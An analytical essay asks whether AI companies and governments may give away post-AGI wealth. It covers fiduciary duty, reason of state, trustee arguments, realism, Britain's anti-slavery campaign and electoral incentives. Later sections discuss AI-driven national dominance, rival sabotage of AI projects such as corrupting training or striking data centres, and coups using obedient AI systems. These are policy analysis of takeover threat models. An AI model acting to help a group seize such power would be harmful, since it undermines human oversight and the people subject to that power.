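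The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic would have a better defence, but its strength would depend on the wording of each company's mandate. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and free medicine paid for by AGI fits that quite well. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of AI as its public benefit. Its directors could defend delaying a model more easily than buying malaria drugs, unless a judge read "for the long-term benefit of humanity" very broadly. They might do better to argue that the company's conduct affects the patients, since after AGI it could affect almost everyone.

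Anthropic's founders would also lose very little by approving the gift. The seven of them each own about 240 million shares, together a little under 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. After that, they will own about 2% between them and still have 50.1% of the general vote. The $500 billion gift would then cost them about $10 billion and the other shareholders $490 billion. This makes it easier for them to act on a moral conclusion, but Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money would apply in an extreme form.

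Anthropic and OpenAI have both given shares to a charitable body before the wealth arrives, which is a safer way to be generous. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price on 20 November 2026, that stock was worth about $75 billion, and the founders' pledges were worth about $120 billion more. Together they come to roughly an eighth of the company. If Anthropic grew to $100 trillion and issued no more shares, they would be worth about $12 trillion, and the directors would not need to justify any of the gifts to investors. But both this eighth and the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake are well short of a majority.

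### What investors can demand in advance

Investors without votes can still refuse to supply more money. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, and about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falls due within a year. It kept about $117 billion from its share sales in November. Several of the buyers of those shares also supply its chips or computing capacity, and their contracts govern when it can draw on further financing. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

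A company with a vast surplus would no longer need investors' money, so pressure from investors should fade as the company becomes able to afford generosity. By then, however, it may have already promised them the surplus. In 2025 OpenAI arranged to raise up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank, but the total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' returns, which ended the non-profit's claim to nearly everything the company might earn after AGI.

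## Whether governments may be generous with their citizens' resources

A government that wanted to spend $500 billion a year on disease control abroad would have fewer legal problems than a company. Legislatures can vote to spend money on foreigners, and taxpayers can seldom sue on the grounds that the spending earned them nothing. The more serious objection is moral, because officials control the money on behalf of the citizens and may have no right to be generous with it. This objection is a modern form of reason of state, a term that covers both governments' tendency to put their own interests first and the argument that they ought to.

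### From Machiavelli to Meinecke

Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written in 1513, contains most of the idea of "reason of state", though he did not use the phrase. He thought that a ruler should do good where possible, but must be able to act against charity, humanity and religion when the state's survival depends on it. He also warned that a prince who wants a reputation for generosity soon runs out of money, taxes the people heavily and makes them hate him. He therefore advised princes to be sparing with their own and their subjects' property, and generous only with other people's, such as the plunder their armies take.

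Giovanni Botero, an Italian priest, made the phrase popular with *The Reason of State* (1589). He defined it as knowledge of how to found, preserve and extend a dominion. Botero disliked how courtiers used it to excuse breaches of God's law, and tried to reconcile it with Christian ethics. But he also warned people who dealt with princes not to rely on friendship, kinship or treaties, because princes would always put their own interests first.

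Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of France from 1624 to 1642, put the state's interest ahead of his Church's. He paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs, and in 1635 he took France to war against them. According to the *Political Testament* attributed to him, Christians should forget injuries to themselves, but magistrates may not forget injuries to the public. An official who forgives a public debt, unlike someone who forgives a personal one, gives up other people's money.

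The German historian Friedrich Meinecke traced the doctrine from Machiavelli to his own time in *Die Idee der Staatsräson* (1924), translated into English as *Machiavellism*. He described statesmen as torn between power and morality, and after the First World War he became much less hopeful that the two could be reconciled. His history shows how regularly rulers put the state first, but a separate argument is needed to establish whether they were right to do so.

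### The trustee argument

The argument that bears most directly on generosity is that officials hold public power and money on behalf of citizens, and that someone who holds property for other people may not sacrifice those people's interests to outsiders, so a government may not be altruistic in the way a person may. For example, a solicitor who gives a client's savings to strangers is a thief, however good the cause, even though it is admirable to give away one's own.

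Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, made a similar argument for American neutrality when France went to war with its neighbours. Critics said the country owed France gratitude for its help in the American Revolution. In *Pacificus No. IV* (1793), Hamilton replied that nations must keep their promises and act justly, but that gratitude goes further because it can require sacrificing one's own interest. He argued that an individual may be generous at their own expense, but that a nation "can rarely be justified" in doing the same, because a government's decisions affect millions of people and their descendants, while a private person's choices mostly affect that person.

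Hamilton thought a nation may do favours that require no sacrifice, that will probably bring a fair return, or that do the recipients essential good "without real detriment" to itself. He did not extend this to serious sacrifices. In the next essay in the series, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Early Republic*, he wrote that nobody could reasonably ask the United States to risk its own safety for France.

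His appeal to numbers is weaker than it looks, because a national gift that costs millions of people something may also help millions, and the effects on them may last just as long. The argument therefore depends on whose money it is, a point the American diplomat George Kennan emphasized two centuries later.

In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985) wrote that government is "an agent, not a principal," and compared it to a lawyer with a client or a doctor with a patient. Its main obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, which he listed as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. Kennan argued that people who take office have already accepted that the state should be sovereign, though a philosopher may question this, and that they need no further moral justification for pursuing these interests.

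Kennan added that providing all this for Americans was such a large task that a government attempting it would have very little energy or attention left for anything else. But he still cared about morality. He regretted supporting the creation of a service for secret operations abroad, and he thought the country had a moral duty to help prevent a major war and the ruin of the natural environment. These duties hardly test his argument because, as he said himself, fulfilling them is also in the national interest.

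### Whether trustees owe anything to outsiders

The premise that officials hold resources for their citizens is plausible for a democracy, but much less so for a dictator who spends the country's oil revenue on palaces. Such a dictator could not honestly refuse to help foreigners by saying that the money belongs to the people.

Even in a democracy, the premise does not settle how much the citizens are entitled to keep. An executor has to pay a dead person's debts before the heirs get anything, and a lawyer may not hide stolen paintings for a client. Similarly, officials may do for citizens only what the citizens could rightly do for themselves. If rich people have a duty to rescue very poor people, a government that does this with their taxes is paying what they owe. Hamilton's argument does not apply to such debts, because he exempted justice and good faith. Much therefore depends on whether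 rich countries owe help to poor foreigners or would be giving it only out of kindness.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1999 that governments have duties to outsiders. He rejected the view that a state is merely "a discretionary association for the mutual advantage of its members", like a club. Arvan (2009), in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy*, sets out Buchanan's argument. If the club view is right, states must aim only to advance their own citizens' interests. But morality sometimes requires states to intervene abroad, for instance to stop a genocide, which means aiming to advance other people's interests. Buchanan concludes that the club view is wrong.

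The argument also applies to a democratic version of the club view, in which the government must do whatever its citizens vote for. Citizens might or might not vote to stop a genocide, and on this version there would be nothing wrong with a world in which every electorate always refused.

Arvan replies that the best-known defenders of the club view never held it in this form. John Locke thought that everyone has a duty to protect the natural rights of all humankind, and that people in extreme need have a right to some of others' surplus. John Rawls required states to promote basic human rights everywhere. On both views, a state must respect certain interests that all people share before it does more for its own members. This is a fair defence of Locke and Rawls, but it concedes most of what Buchanan wanted. A committed follower of Hamilton would do better to reject Buchanan's assumption that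 states must intervene even when doing so requires significant sacrifices.

In *Fellow Countrymen* (1988), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asks why governments have special duties to their citizens. He points out that governments treat citizens worse than foreigners in some ways. A state may conscript its own people, tax them and dam their rivers, but it may not do these things to people living in another country. One explanation is that citizens accept such burdens in return for benefits, as members of a mutual-benefit society. This would imply that a country should give full membership to foreign workers who contribute for decades, which countries often do not do. It would also imply that a country should expel citizens with severe disabilities who will never contribute as much as they receive, which almost everyone thinks would be wrong.

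Goodin concludes that special duties are general duties that have been shared out. If a hundred people on a beach all swim out to save one person, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. A hospital gives each patient a particular doctor because this works better than having every doctor spend a few minutes with every patient. States look after their own citizens for the same reason. The arrangement is justified only if everybody has a capable protector, and when somebody, such as a refugee, has none, all states share the responsibility. If some states have too many people for their resources, other states should help them or resources should be reallocated.

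Post-AGI wealth could make this mismatch extreme. Suppose one country has ten million citizens and $100 trillion, or $10 million each, while another has 100 million citizens and $100 billion, or $1,000 each. On the mutual-benefit view, the rich country may keep everything it has. On Goodin's view, the system that gave the rich country a special duty to its own citizens has failed, and the country cannot use that duty as a reason to refuse help.

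Some philosophers reject the idea that all special duties come from general ones. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) report in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* that Samuel Scheffler thinks some relationships are valuable in themselves and create their own responsibilities. A mother, for example, does not look after her child because somebody assigned her the job. If citizenship is a relationship of this kind, the rich country's citizens would keep some priority even when the world's resources were very badly distributed. But Scheffler thinks such responsibilities have to be balanced against equality, so they would not justify keeping all $100 trillion.

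### States as trustees for humanity

The legal scholars Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle (2018), in *The Internal Morality of International Law*, describe states as fiduciaries of humanity as well as of their own people. In their theory, international law allows a state to use public power only in ways that people could understand as being on behalf of everyone subject to that power. A health warning on cigarette packets passes this test even though it limits the tobacco company's freedom of expression. Torture fails because no government can plausibly claim to torture someone on that person's behalf.

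Refugees are their clearest case. International law divides the earth's surface among states, so a person turned away by every state would be trespassing wherever they stood. Nobody could then say that this division was made on behalf of all humanity, including the refugee. States may therefore control their territory only if they help protect people who have nowhere else to go.

This theory supports admitting refugees better than it supports paying for hospitals abroad, because a refugee at the border is subject to the state's power and a malaria patient 5,000 miles away usually is not. One could argue that the patient is subject to the rules that let a few countries own almost everything, but that would extend the theory a long way. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, argue that states must also work together on matters of common concern, such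 as oceans, pollution and human rights, even where no treaty requires it. A duty to cooperate for mutual benefit still demands less than a duty to give away most of a surplus.

### If citizens agree, or already have enough

A trustee may usually give property away if all the beneficiaries are capable adults who agree to it. Citizens will never all agree, and some of them are children. But a government that needed unanimous consent could not build roads either, and most people accept that a majority may tax a minority to pay for them.

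Defenders of the trustee argument can reply that roads benefit the people who pay for them, at least on average, while foreign aid is meant for others. But governments also tax people to pay for the lifelong care of severely disabled citizens, and few people think a minority's possible objection makes this wrong. If a majority may spend a dissenter's taxes on a moral purpose at home, spending them abroad cannot be wrong merely because consent is not unanimous. The objection has to be that foreigners should matter less to the government, which is the point in dispute.

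Very large gifts might still need more than an ordinary vote. In a later chapter, *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*, Buchanan accepts that a state's primary duty is to its own citizens, and argues that states therefore need special procedures for authorising wars to protect people elsewhere. A country could require something similar, such as a referendum, before giving away half its wealth. It could also let objectors take their share in cash. If the country with $100 trillion gave away half, each objector would keep $5 million. But many supporters might then take the money too, because the vote would no longer bind everyone.

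If citizens already have more than they can use, the trustee argument is much weaker, even without a vote. Hamilton allowed gifts that do essential good without really harming the giver. Kennan's worry about energy and attention would also matter less to a government with millions of capable AI workers. The professionals Kennan compared governments to can also finish their work. A doctor has no duty to keep treating a patient who is well, whereas a fund manager can always try to earn more.

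Suppose each of the ten million citizens could use at most $2 million to improve their life. Together they would need $20 trillion, and the government could give away the other $80 trillion without reducing their well-being. Spending on security may have no such limit, because a state may need to keep up with its rivals however rich it is.

Future citizens complicate this further, because Hamilton counted them among the people a government serves. If the country expected to have a billion more citizens, providing $2 million for each would take $2,000 trillion and leave no surplus. But economic growth might make those people rich without the present government's help. Officials who count every possible descendant as a beneficiary but ignore that growth will never find a surplus.

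### When a leader should decline to act

If the trustee argument succeeds even in part, a leader who declines to act on a private moral conclusion may be acting rightly. For example, a president might decide, after years of thought, that most of the country's surplus should go to people abroad, though the voters have not considered the idea and the law gives her no authority to do it. If she leaves the money where it is, she may be respecting the limits of her job, as a judge does when he applies a statute he would have voted against. From outside, her restraint would look the same as an institution failing to do what morality recommends.

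A president who thinks the world's wealth is badly distributed may be right not to give away her citizens' resources, even if her conclusion is true. Goodin thinks that people should usually let the appointed lifeguard do the job, and discuss new appointments "at another level, and in another forum". The president can campaign for a change, propose a treaty, ask the legislature for the money and give away her own. An aid minister with a budget for the purpose already has permission to spend it.

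The sociologist Max Weber gave politicians a different reason for caution. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture in Munich, he distinguished an ethic of conviction, in which people do what is right and leave the results to God, from an ethic of responsibility, in which they answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Suppose the president secretly diverts $500 billion to malaria control, and the scandal brings in a government that abolishes all foreign aid. Under an ethic of responsibility, she has to count the patients who lose their treatment. But this ethic does not limit the count to her own citizens. If the secret gift would do more good than harm overall, Weber's distinction gives her no reason to refuse, but the trustee argument still might.

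Michael Walzer's essay *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) concerns leaders who do the right thing and are still guilty of a wrong. In his best-known example, a leader orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where bombs are hidden in a city's apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the order might be right, but that a good person who gave it would feel guilty, and should. A president who lets foreigners die of a curable disease because she has no authority to pay for the cure may be in a similar position. If she regrets it, she has a reason to ask for the authority, but a president who thought she owed foreigners nothing would lack this reason.

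The president could also knowingly do wrong to help the foreigners, by spending the money without permission. Walzer, who called this problem "dirty hands", preferred the example of the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who accept execution as punishment for what they have done. If she followed their example, she would announce the gift and accept removal from office and a trial. That would distinguish her from an embezzler, although the citizens would still have lost the money.

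The trustee argument is much stronger as a reason for declining to fund hospitals abroad than as a reason for continuing to poison another country's river, because acting on behalf of citizens does not excuse a government that does harm. A lawyer, for example, may refuse to give a client's money to the neighbours, but may not burn down their house for the client's benefit.

### When the argument is a pretext

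Governments can also cite their duty as trustees when they simply do not want to act, or when they are protecting their own interests. In 1971 a White House team burgled the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. John Ehrlichman, one of President Nixon's closest advisers, defended the burglary as a matter of national security. Even on Kennan's view, a government loses its protection from moral criticism if it defines security extravagantly, or refuses to accept that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own.

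A small cost is another warning sign. During the 1994 Rwandan genocide, American officials considered jamming a radio station that was urging listeners to kill Tutsis. In *Bystanders to Genocide* (2001), Samantha Power quotes a Pentagon memorandum that advised against it, partly because the aircraft would cost about $8,500 an hour. Flying one around the clock for a hundred days would have cost about $20 million, or less than ten cents per American. Officials also doubted whether jamming would work and whether it was legal, and those doubts deserved an answer, but saving each taxpayer ten cents was not a serious reason to refuse.

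A government also invites suspicion if it says its citizens would never agree to a gift but avoids asking them, or if it cites its duty to taxpayers while spending heavily on prestige projects that do little for anyone. Very rich governments will have the easier excuse that they are saving for future generations. One way to test this excuse is to ask how much would be enough. Sincere officials should be able to give a figure, explain how they reached it, and say what they will do with any money above it.

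## Whether overwhelming power would free a state from security competition

A government that had provided for all its citizens could still refuse to give away the surplus, because a hostile state might then overtake it. This worry would remain even if the trustee argument failed, because it does not depend on whose money it is. But AGI might make one state too powerful for anyone to threaten, and if fear of rivals is the main thing holding states back, that state should be free to act on its moral conclusions.

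### How rivalry restrains a well-meaning state

Realists, one of the main schools of thought about international relations, start from the fact that no authority stands above states. A person who fears a violent neighbour can call the police, but a state has to protect itself. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, which summarizes an essay by the realist Kenneth Waltz, explains that no state can therefore be sure a friend will not become an enemy, and that the spread of democracy does not change this.

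Intentions are hard to see, and they can change faster than armies. A neighbour with a peaceful government and 5,000 combat drones might elect a hostile government next year and still have the drones. Cautious governments therefore compare their own strength with what other states could do, so giving a large gift can be dangerous even for a state that is growing richer.

The security dilemma adds to the problem. Robert Jervis pointed out in the best-known account of it, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose one country builds a missile shield purely for defence. Its neighbour can no longer count on retaliating against an attack, so it builds more missiles, and the first country responds by enlarging the shield. Both countries now have less money for anything else, even though both may only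 have wanted to be left alone.

Jervis thought that states could sometimes cooperate despite the security dilemma, especially if being cheated would do them little harm and each expected the other to keep its word. Two very rich states that each gave away 1% of their income might meet these conditions. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic and finds that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always respond by competing.

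In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape argue that realism implies an expensive moral policy would require all the important military powers to take part and share the cost equally, because any state that stayed out would gain on the others. For example, if Britain, France and the United States had worked together to suppress the slave trade in the nineteenth century, all three would have lost ground to Prussia, Russia and Austria.

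### What a lone great power can do

The realist John Mearsheimer thinks a state can escape these pressures if it is the only great power. In *Realism and Restraint* (2019), he argues that only such a state can pursue "liberal hegemony", which means using its power to protect people's rights abroad and turn other countries into liberal democracies. Even a liberal state must attend to the balance of power when it has rivals.

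Mearsheimer does not think a state should use this freedom. He thinks states that try to remake others usually harm the people they mean to help, because nationalism leads people to resist foreign interference and the foreigners seldom understand the country. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These reasons count against a dominant state overthrowing governments, but much less against it paying for hospitals.

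Other scholars doubt that the United States was following its ideals. In a roundtable on the book from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Pitts objects that Mearsheimer exaggerates American efforts to spread democracy and plays down American support for illiberal regimes that served the country's interests. A state without rivals is freer to pursue its other goals as well as its ideals.

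Waltz warned in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even if it acts with restraint. They cannot know who will govern it later, and no equally strong state can protect them.

The political scientist Nuno Monteiro built a theory on this problem. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), he reports that the United States was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, or 59% of the time. Great powers spent 18% of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, when there were several of them, and 16% during the Cold War, when there were two. The 59% figure comes from one country and four wars, so it is weak evidence that having a single great power causes wars. Monteiro accepts that the period is too short to test his theory.

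His explanation is that a weak state on bad terms with the only great power has to defend itself alone. It may try to build nuclear weapons, and the great power may attack before the weapons are ready. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "we don't have a patron anymore", because the Soviet Union was no longer willing to protect Iraq.

In a later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that the United States can keep its military lead only if it lets other large economies grow, since trying to hold them back would give them a reason to arm. If they grow, their economies might overtake the American one. A dominant state that followed this advice would be fairly generous to other countries in economic matters, but it would do so to protect its own position.

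### Aid and intervention after the Cold War

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the main donor countries' aid fell from 0.33% of their combined national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997, according to OECD figures. It should have risen if fear of rivals had been the main limit on rich countries' generosity. Some Cold War aid had been a way of buying allies, and donors no longer had to compete with Moscow for them. Many governments were also trying to reduce their deficits after a recession. Aid was back above 0.3% by 2010, although the United States still had no equal, so the number of great powers is a poor guide to how much rich countries give.

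Rivalry with Russia contributed to a large cut in British aid. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, to help raise defence spending from 2.3% to 2.5%. He said he was not happy about the cut, but that Russia's war in Ukraine had made more defence spending necessary. Anneliese Dodds, the minister responsible for aid, agreed that defence needed more money but resigned over the decision to take it from aid. She had expected the cabinet to discuss taxes and the government's borrowing rules as well.

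Dodds's objection matters because the threat from Russia could explain why Britain needed more weapons, but not why people in poor countries should pay for them. Starmer's government had promised not to raise the main taxes, and few British voters would change their vote over aid. Britain had also cut aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income in 2021, and blamed the cost of the pandemic. The United States cut aid much more deeply than Britain in 2025, and its government mainly argued that aid was wasteful and did not serve American interests.

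American decisions about military intervention in the 1990s varied just as much, although the United States had no equal rival throughout the decade. It did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, but in 1999 it led NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in response to Serbian violence against Kosovo's Albanians, which was on a far smaller scale than the killing in Rwanda.

One explanation is that Kosovo is in Europe, where the United States had allies and a reputation to protect. Mearsheimer thinks the only regions outside the Americas that matter to the United States are Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf, and that it should not fight wars in Africa. Another explanation is that American leaders were wary of intervening in Africa after 18 American soldiers died in Somalia in 1993. Both explanations suggest that a state with no serious rivals may still refuse to accept small losses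 for people in places it considers unimportant.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape chose to study Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade because they considered it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count a policy as costly moral action only if its supporters justify it on moral grounds and it leaves the country's citizens worse off overall, in money, lives or security. Most important political groups must also bear some of the losses, which excludes policies that a small group imposes at everyone else's expense.

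Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year. By comparison, they put rich countries' aid between 1975 and 1996 at 0.33% of income, or 0.23% excluding aid that recipients had to spend on the donor's goods.

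The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because naval patrols, diplomacy and legal work cost Britain only 0.05% of national income a year. Adding the compensation paid to slave owners and the lost customs revenue brings the total to 0.22%, almost the same as the later figure for untied aid. The rest of the cost came from lost trade and more expensive sugar, so much of what Britain gave up was money it would have made from slavery. A country that stops profiting from a crime is not being generous in the way that a donor of medicine is. But British shoppers and merchants still bore the loss, and many of them knew it. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned for abolition even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

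Britain's antislavery campaign is a problem for realism because Britain had serious rivals for most of this period and annoyed several of them. France resented British searches of its ships, and in 1845 Britain had to suspend the agreement that allowed them. The dispute helped push Britain towards Russia, its main strategic rival. The campaign also led to war scares with the United States in 1841 and with Spain in 1853. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, while competitors who used slaves expanded.

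Kaufmann and Pape found that domestic politics mattered most. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish the country. They made up about 21% of voters after the electoral reform of 1832. The gap between the two main parties was often smaller than this, so either party risked defeat if it lost their votes. In 1841 the government tried to cut the duties that kept out slave-grown sugar. The opposition leader, Robert Peel, sided with the abolitionists, 33 of the government's MPs deserted it, and it fell.

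Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain between politicians and a determined moral minority a "saintly logroll". Its limits showed in 1846, when Parliament decided to equalise the duties after a popular campaign for cheaper sugar, and demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba. But in 1850 MPs defeated a motion to withdraw the African patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan's analysis of the votes on ending the patrols also found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting the patrols.

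Power still affected how Britain conducted the campaign. Britain searched Portuguese and Brazilian ships without permission, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. When it tried to check ships flying the American flag in 1841, the United States objected fiercely and Britain backed down. Domestic politics explains why Britain wanted to end the trade, but its naval strength helps explain why it could coerce Brazil and not the United States. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises treating the campaign as a model and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

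This case shows that a state can make large sacrifices for sixty years while still facing rivals. As Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge, one extreme case is not enough to tell how often such campaigns succeed.

### Whether AI could put one country beyond its rivals

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how a country might become dominant without conquering anyone. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

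Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose the world consists of two separate economies, one with 60% of output and the other with 40%. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. The equation cannot hold forever, because it implies infinite output at a fixed date, but a country would not need infinite output to dominate.

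Under this kind of growth, early generosity could greatly weaken the giver. If the two economies began with 51% and 49% of world output, and the leader immediately gave 4% of its productive capacity to the other, it would become the smaller economy and keep falling further behind. With ordinary exponential growth, the same gift would reduce its share of world output by about two percentage points, and the shares would then stay the same.

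Countries also trade with one another, so the rest of the world could combine against a leader. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain increased its share of world output about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a comparable gain from AI might take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

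Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They could take apart its robots, steal its software or train their own AI on the output of its models. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from exporting much of what they make, even though this would make the country poorer for a time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought copying might become much harder once AI did all the sensitive work, because no human employees would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

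A country that took this route to dominance so that it could be generous would have to spend years refusing to share the robots, medicines and AI systems that poor countries needed most before it could safely give everything away. Davidson thinks American values would make such a policy unpopular, and that one of the likelier ways it could happen is if a small, power-seeking group took over the government. The people most willing to pursue dominance may therefore be less likely than others to use it well.

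### Sabotage on the way to dominance

Davidson leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they would. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. If a rival builds it and loses control, every country is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project.

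Rival states could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, attack the power supply or cooling systems of its data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting a project from all this is impractical. Building the data centres underground could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter attempts at dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war, and they call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

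*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence might help but would probably slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. Deterrence could also lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their systems from hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten those systems only with missiles, which would be very unstable.

History gives another reason for doubt. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. Slow economic growth might be even harder to deter than a weapons programme, because a rise in a country's share of world output from 48% to 52% would not obviously justify a missile strike.

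Good intentions would not protect the leading state from sabotage. Even if its president sincerely promised to spend most of the new wealth on the world's poor, rivals would have to trust that president and every later one, while losing the power to hold any of them to the promise. A later section considers whether AI could help states verify such agreements. Without verification, the leading state might do better to give rivals a share of the wealth, or of control over the AI, before becoming dominant.

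### What a dominant state would still fear

Suppose a country ended up with 90% of the world's resources. It could spend 88% of them on curing disease abroad and still have slightly more left than all other countries combined. If it instead gave resources to foreign governments that could turn them into weapons, it could give away only about 44% before the others caught up. Either amount would be far more than any state gives today.

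But a government that wanted to stay nine times as strong as everyone else combined could not give anything away. Powerful states tend to want a large margin. In the late nineteenth century, Britain wanted a navy as strong as the next two combined. By 2014, according to Monteiro, the American fleet was larger than the other 17 ocean-going navies combined, and the United States had accounted for almost half of the world's military spending over the previous decade. No other country could compete with it militarily worldwide.

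A dominant state could also have a moral reason to keep its wealth. Kaufmann and Pape point out that people who think their society is already just should hesitate to weaken it, because it may later need its strength to defend what it has achieved. Some British conservatives who agreed that slavery was wrong opposed abolition on these grounds. The leaders of a dominant state might similarly believe that the future depended on their staying in charge. They could then always cite a possible challenger, perhaps a century away, as a reason to postpone the gift.

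A state with overwhelming power could remove all foreign challengers by controlling how every other state behaves. Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply to such a world, because there would be an authority above states. That might end the security dilemma, but other countries would lose their independence, and establishing the authority by force would be a serious wrong.

Leaders would then have more to fear from people inside their own country. Davidson describes a world of 100 people with equal shares of the economy, in which 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Economically, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a national government could prevent parts of its own economy from breaking away, so the struggle might be over who controls the government.

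A company could also become a threat. In another of Davidson's examples, a firm with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can copy itself every month. Nine months later it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this unlikely but possible, and expects the government to have strong security reasons to intervene. A president worried about such a company, or about a coup by officials with obedient AI systems, might keep much of the surplus under close control even if no foreign country posed a threat.

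## How elections limit leaders who want to act on principle

In a democracy, leaders with no foreign rivals to fear can still lose the next election. How much this restrains them depends on how strongly they hold a moral conclusion, how much they want to stay in office and how many votes they would lose by acting on it.

Let m be the value a leader places on acting on the conclusion, R the value they place on another term, and p their chance of winning it if they do nothing. Acting lowers that chance by d. Doing nothing is worth pR to the leader, and acting is worth m + (p − d)R, so the leader acts only if

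m > dR

Suppose a president values another term at 100 points, and a $500 billion gift to disease control abroad would cut her chance of re-election from 60% to 40%. She makes the gift only if it is worth more than 20 points to her. In her final term she has no re-election to lose, so even a weak conviction is enough. If she is so popular that the gift would only cut her chance from 95% to 93%, it has to be worth more than 2 points. The threshold is also 2 points in the close race if nine-tenths of the voters who would have turned against her never hear about the gift.

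Inattentive voters are less helpful when the right policy is popular and d is therefore negative. A president who cares nothing about malaria will still pay to cure it if enough voters notice, but she loses that reason in her final term.

A leader can want to stay in office for unselfish reasons. The president might have five other reforms planned for her next term, each as valuable to her as the gift, and expect her opponent to pass none of them. R is then at least 5m, and she should make the gift only if it lowers her chance of re-election by less than 20 percentage points. A leader with many good plans may therefore be more cautious than a leader with one, and could keep postponing the least popular plan until she leaves office.

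### Trustees and delegates

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Political theorists call a representative who takes Burke's view a trustee, and one who votes as constituents wish a delegate.

Burke later supported freer trade with Ireland and lighter penalties for Catholics. Both were unpopular in Bristol, and he withdrew from the 1780 election there when he saw that he would lose. His patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a seat at Malton, which Rockingham's family controlled. Burke then depended on that family, instead of Bristol's merchants, to stay in Parliament. While he held the Malton seat, he spent years prosecuting Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for abuses against Indians, who had no vote in British elections.

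A politician who wants to act on their own judgment (a trustee) but also values office may behave just like one who wants to follow voters' wishes (a delegate) whenever the threat from voters is large. A politician's record therefore seldom reveals which of the two they are, unless that threat changes.

### Governors who cannot run again

Term limits remove the threat of losing re-election for leaders in their final term. *How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) uses them to study environmental spending by American governors. In its model, most people vote on a main issue such as taxes, but a few vote on a secondary issue such as the environment, gun control or foreign aid. Governors go against their own view of the secondary issue if the extra votes are worth more to them than the discomfort of doing so.

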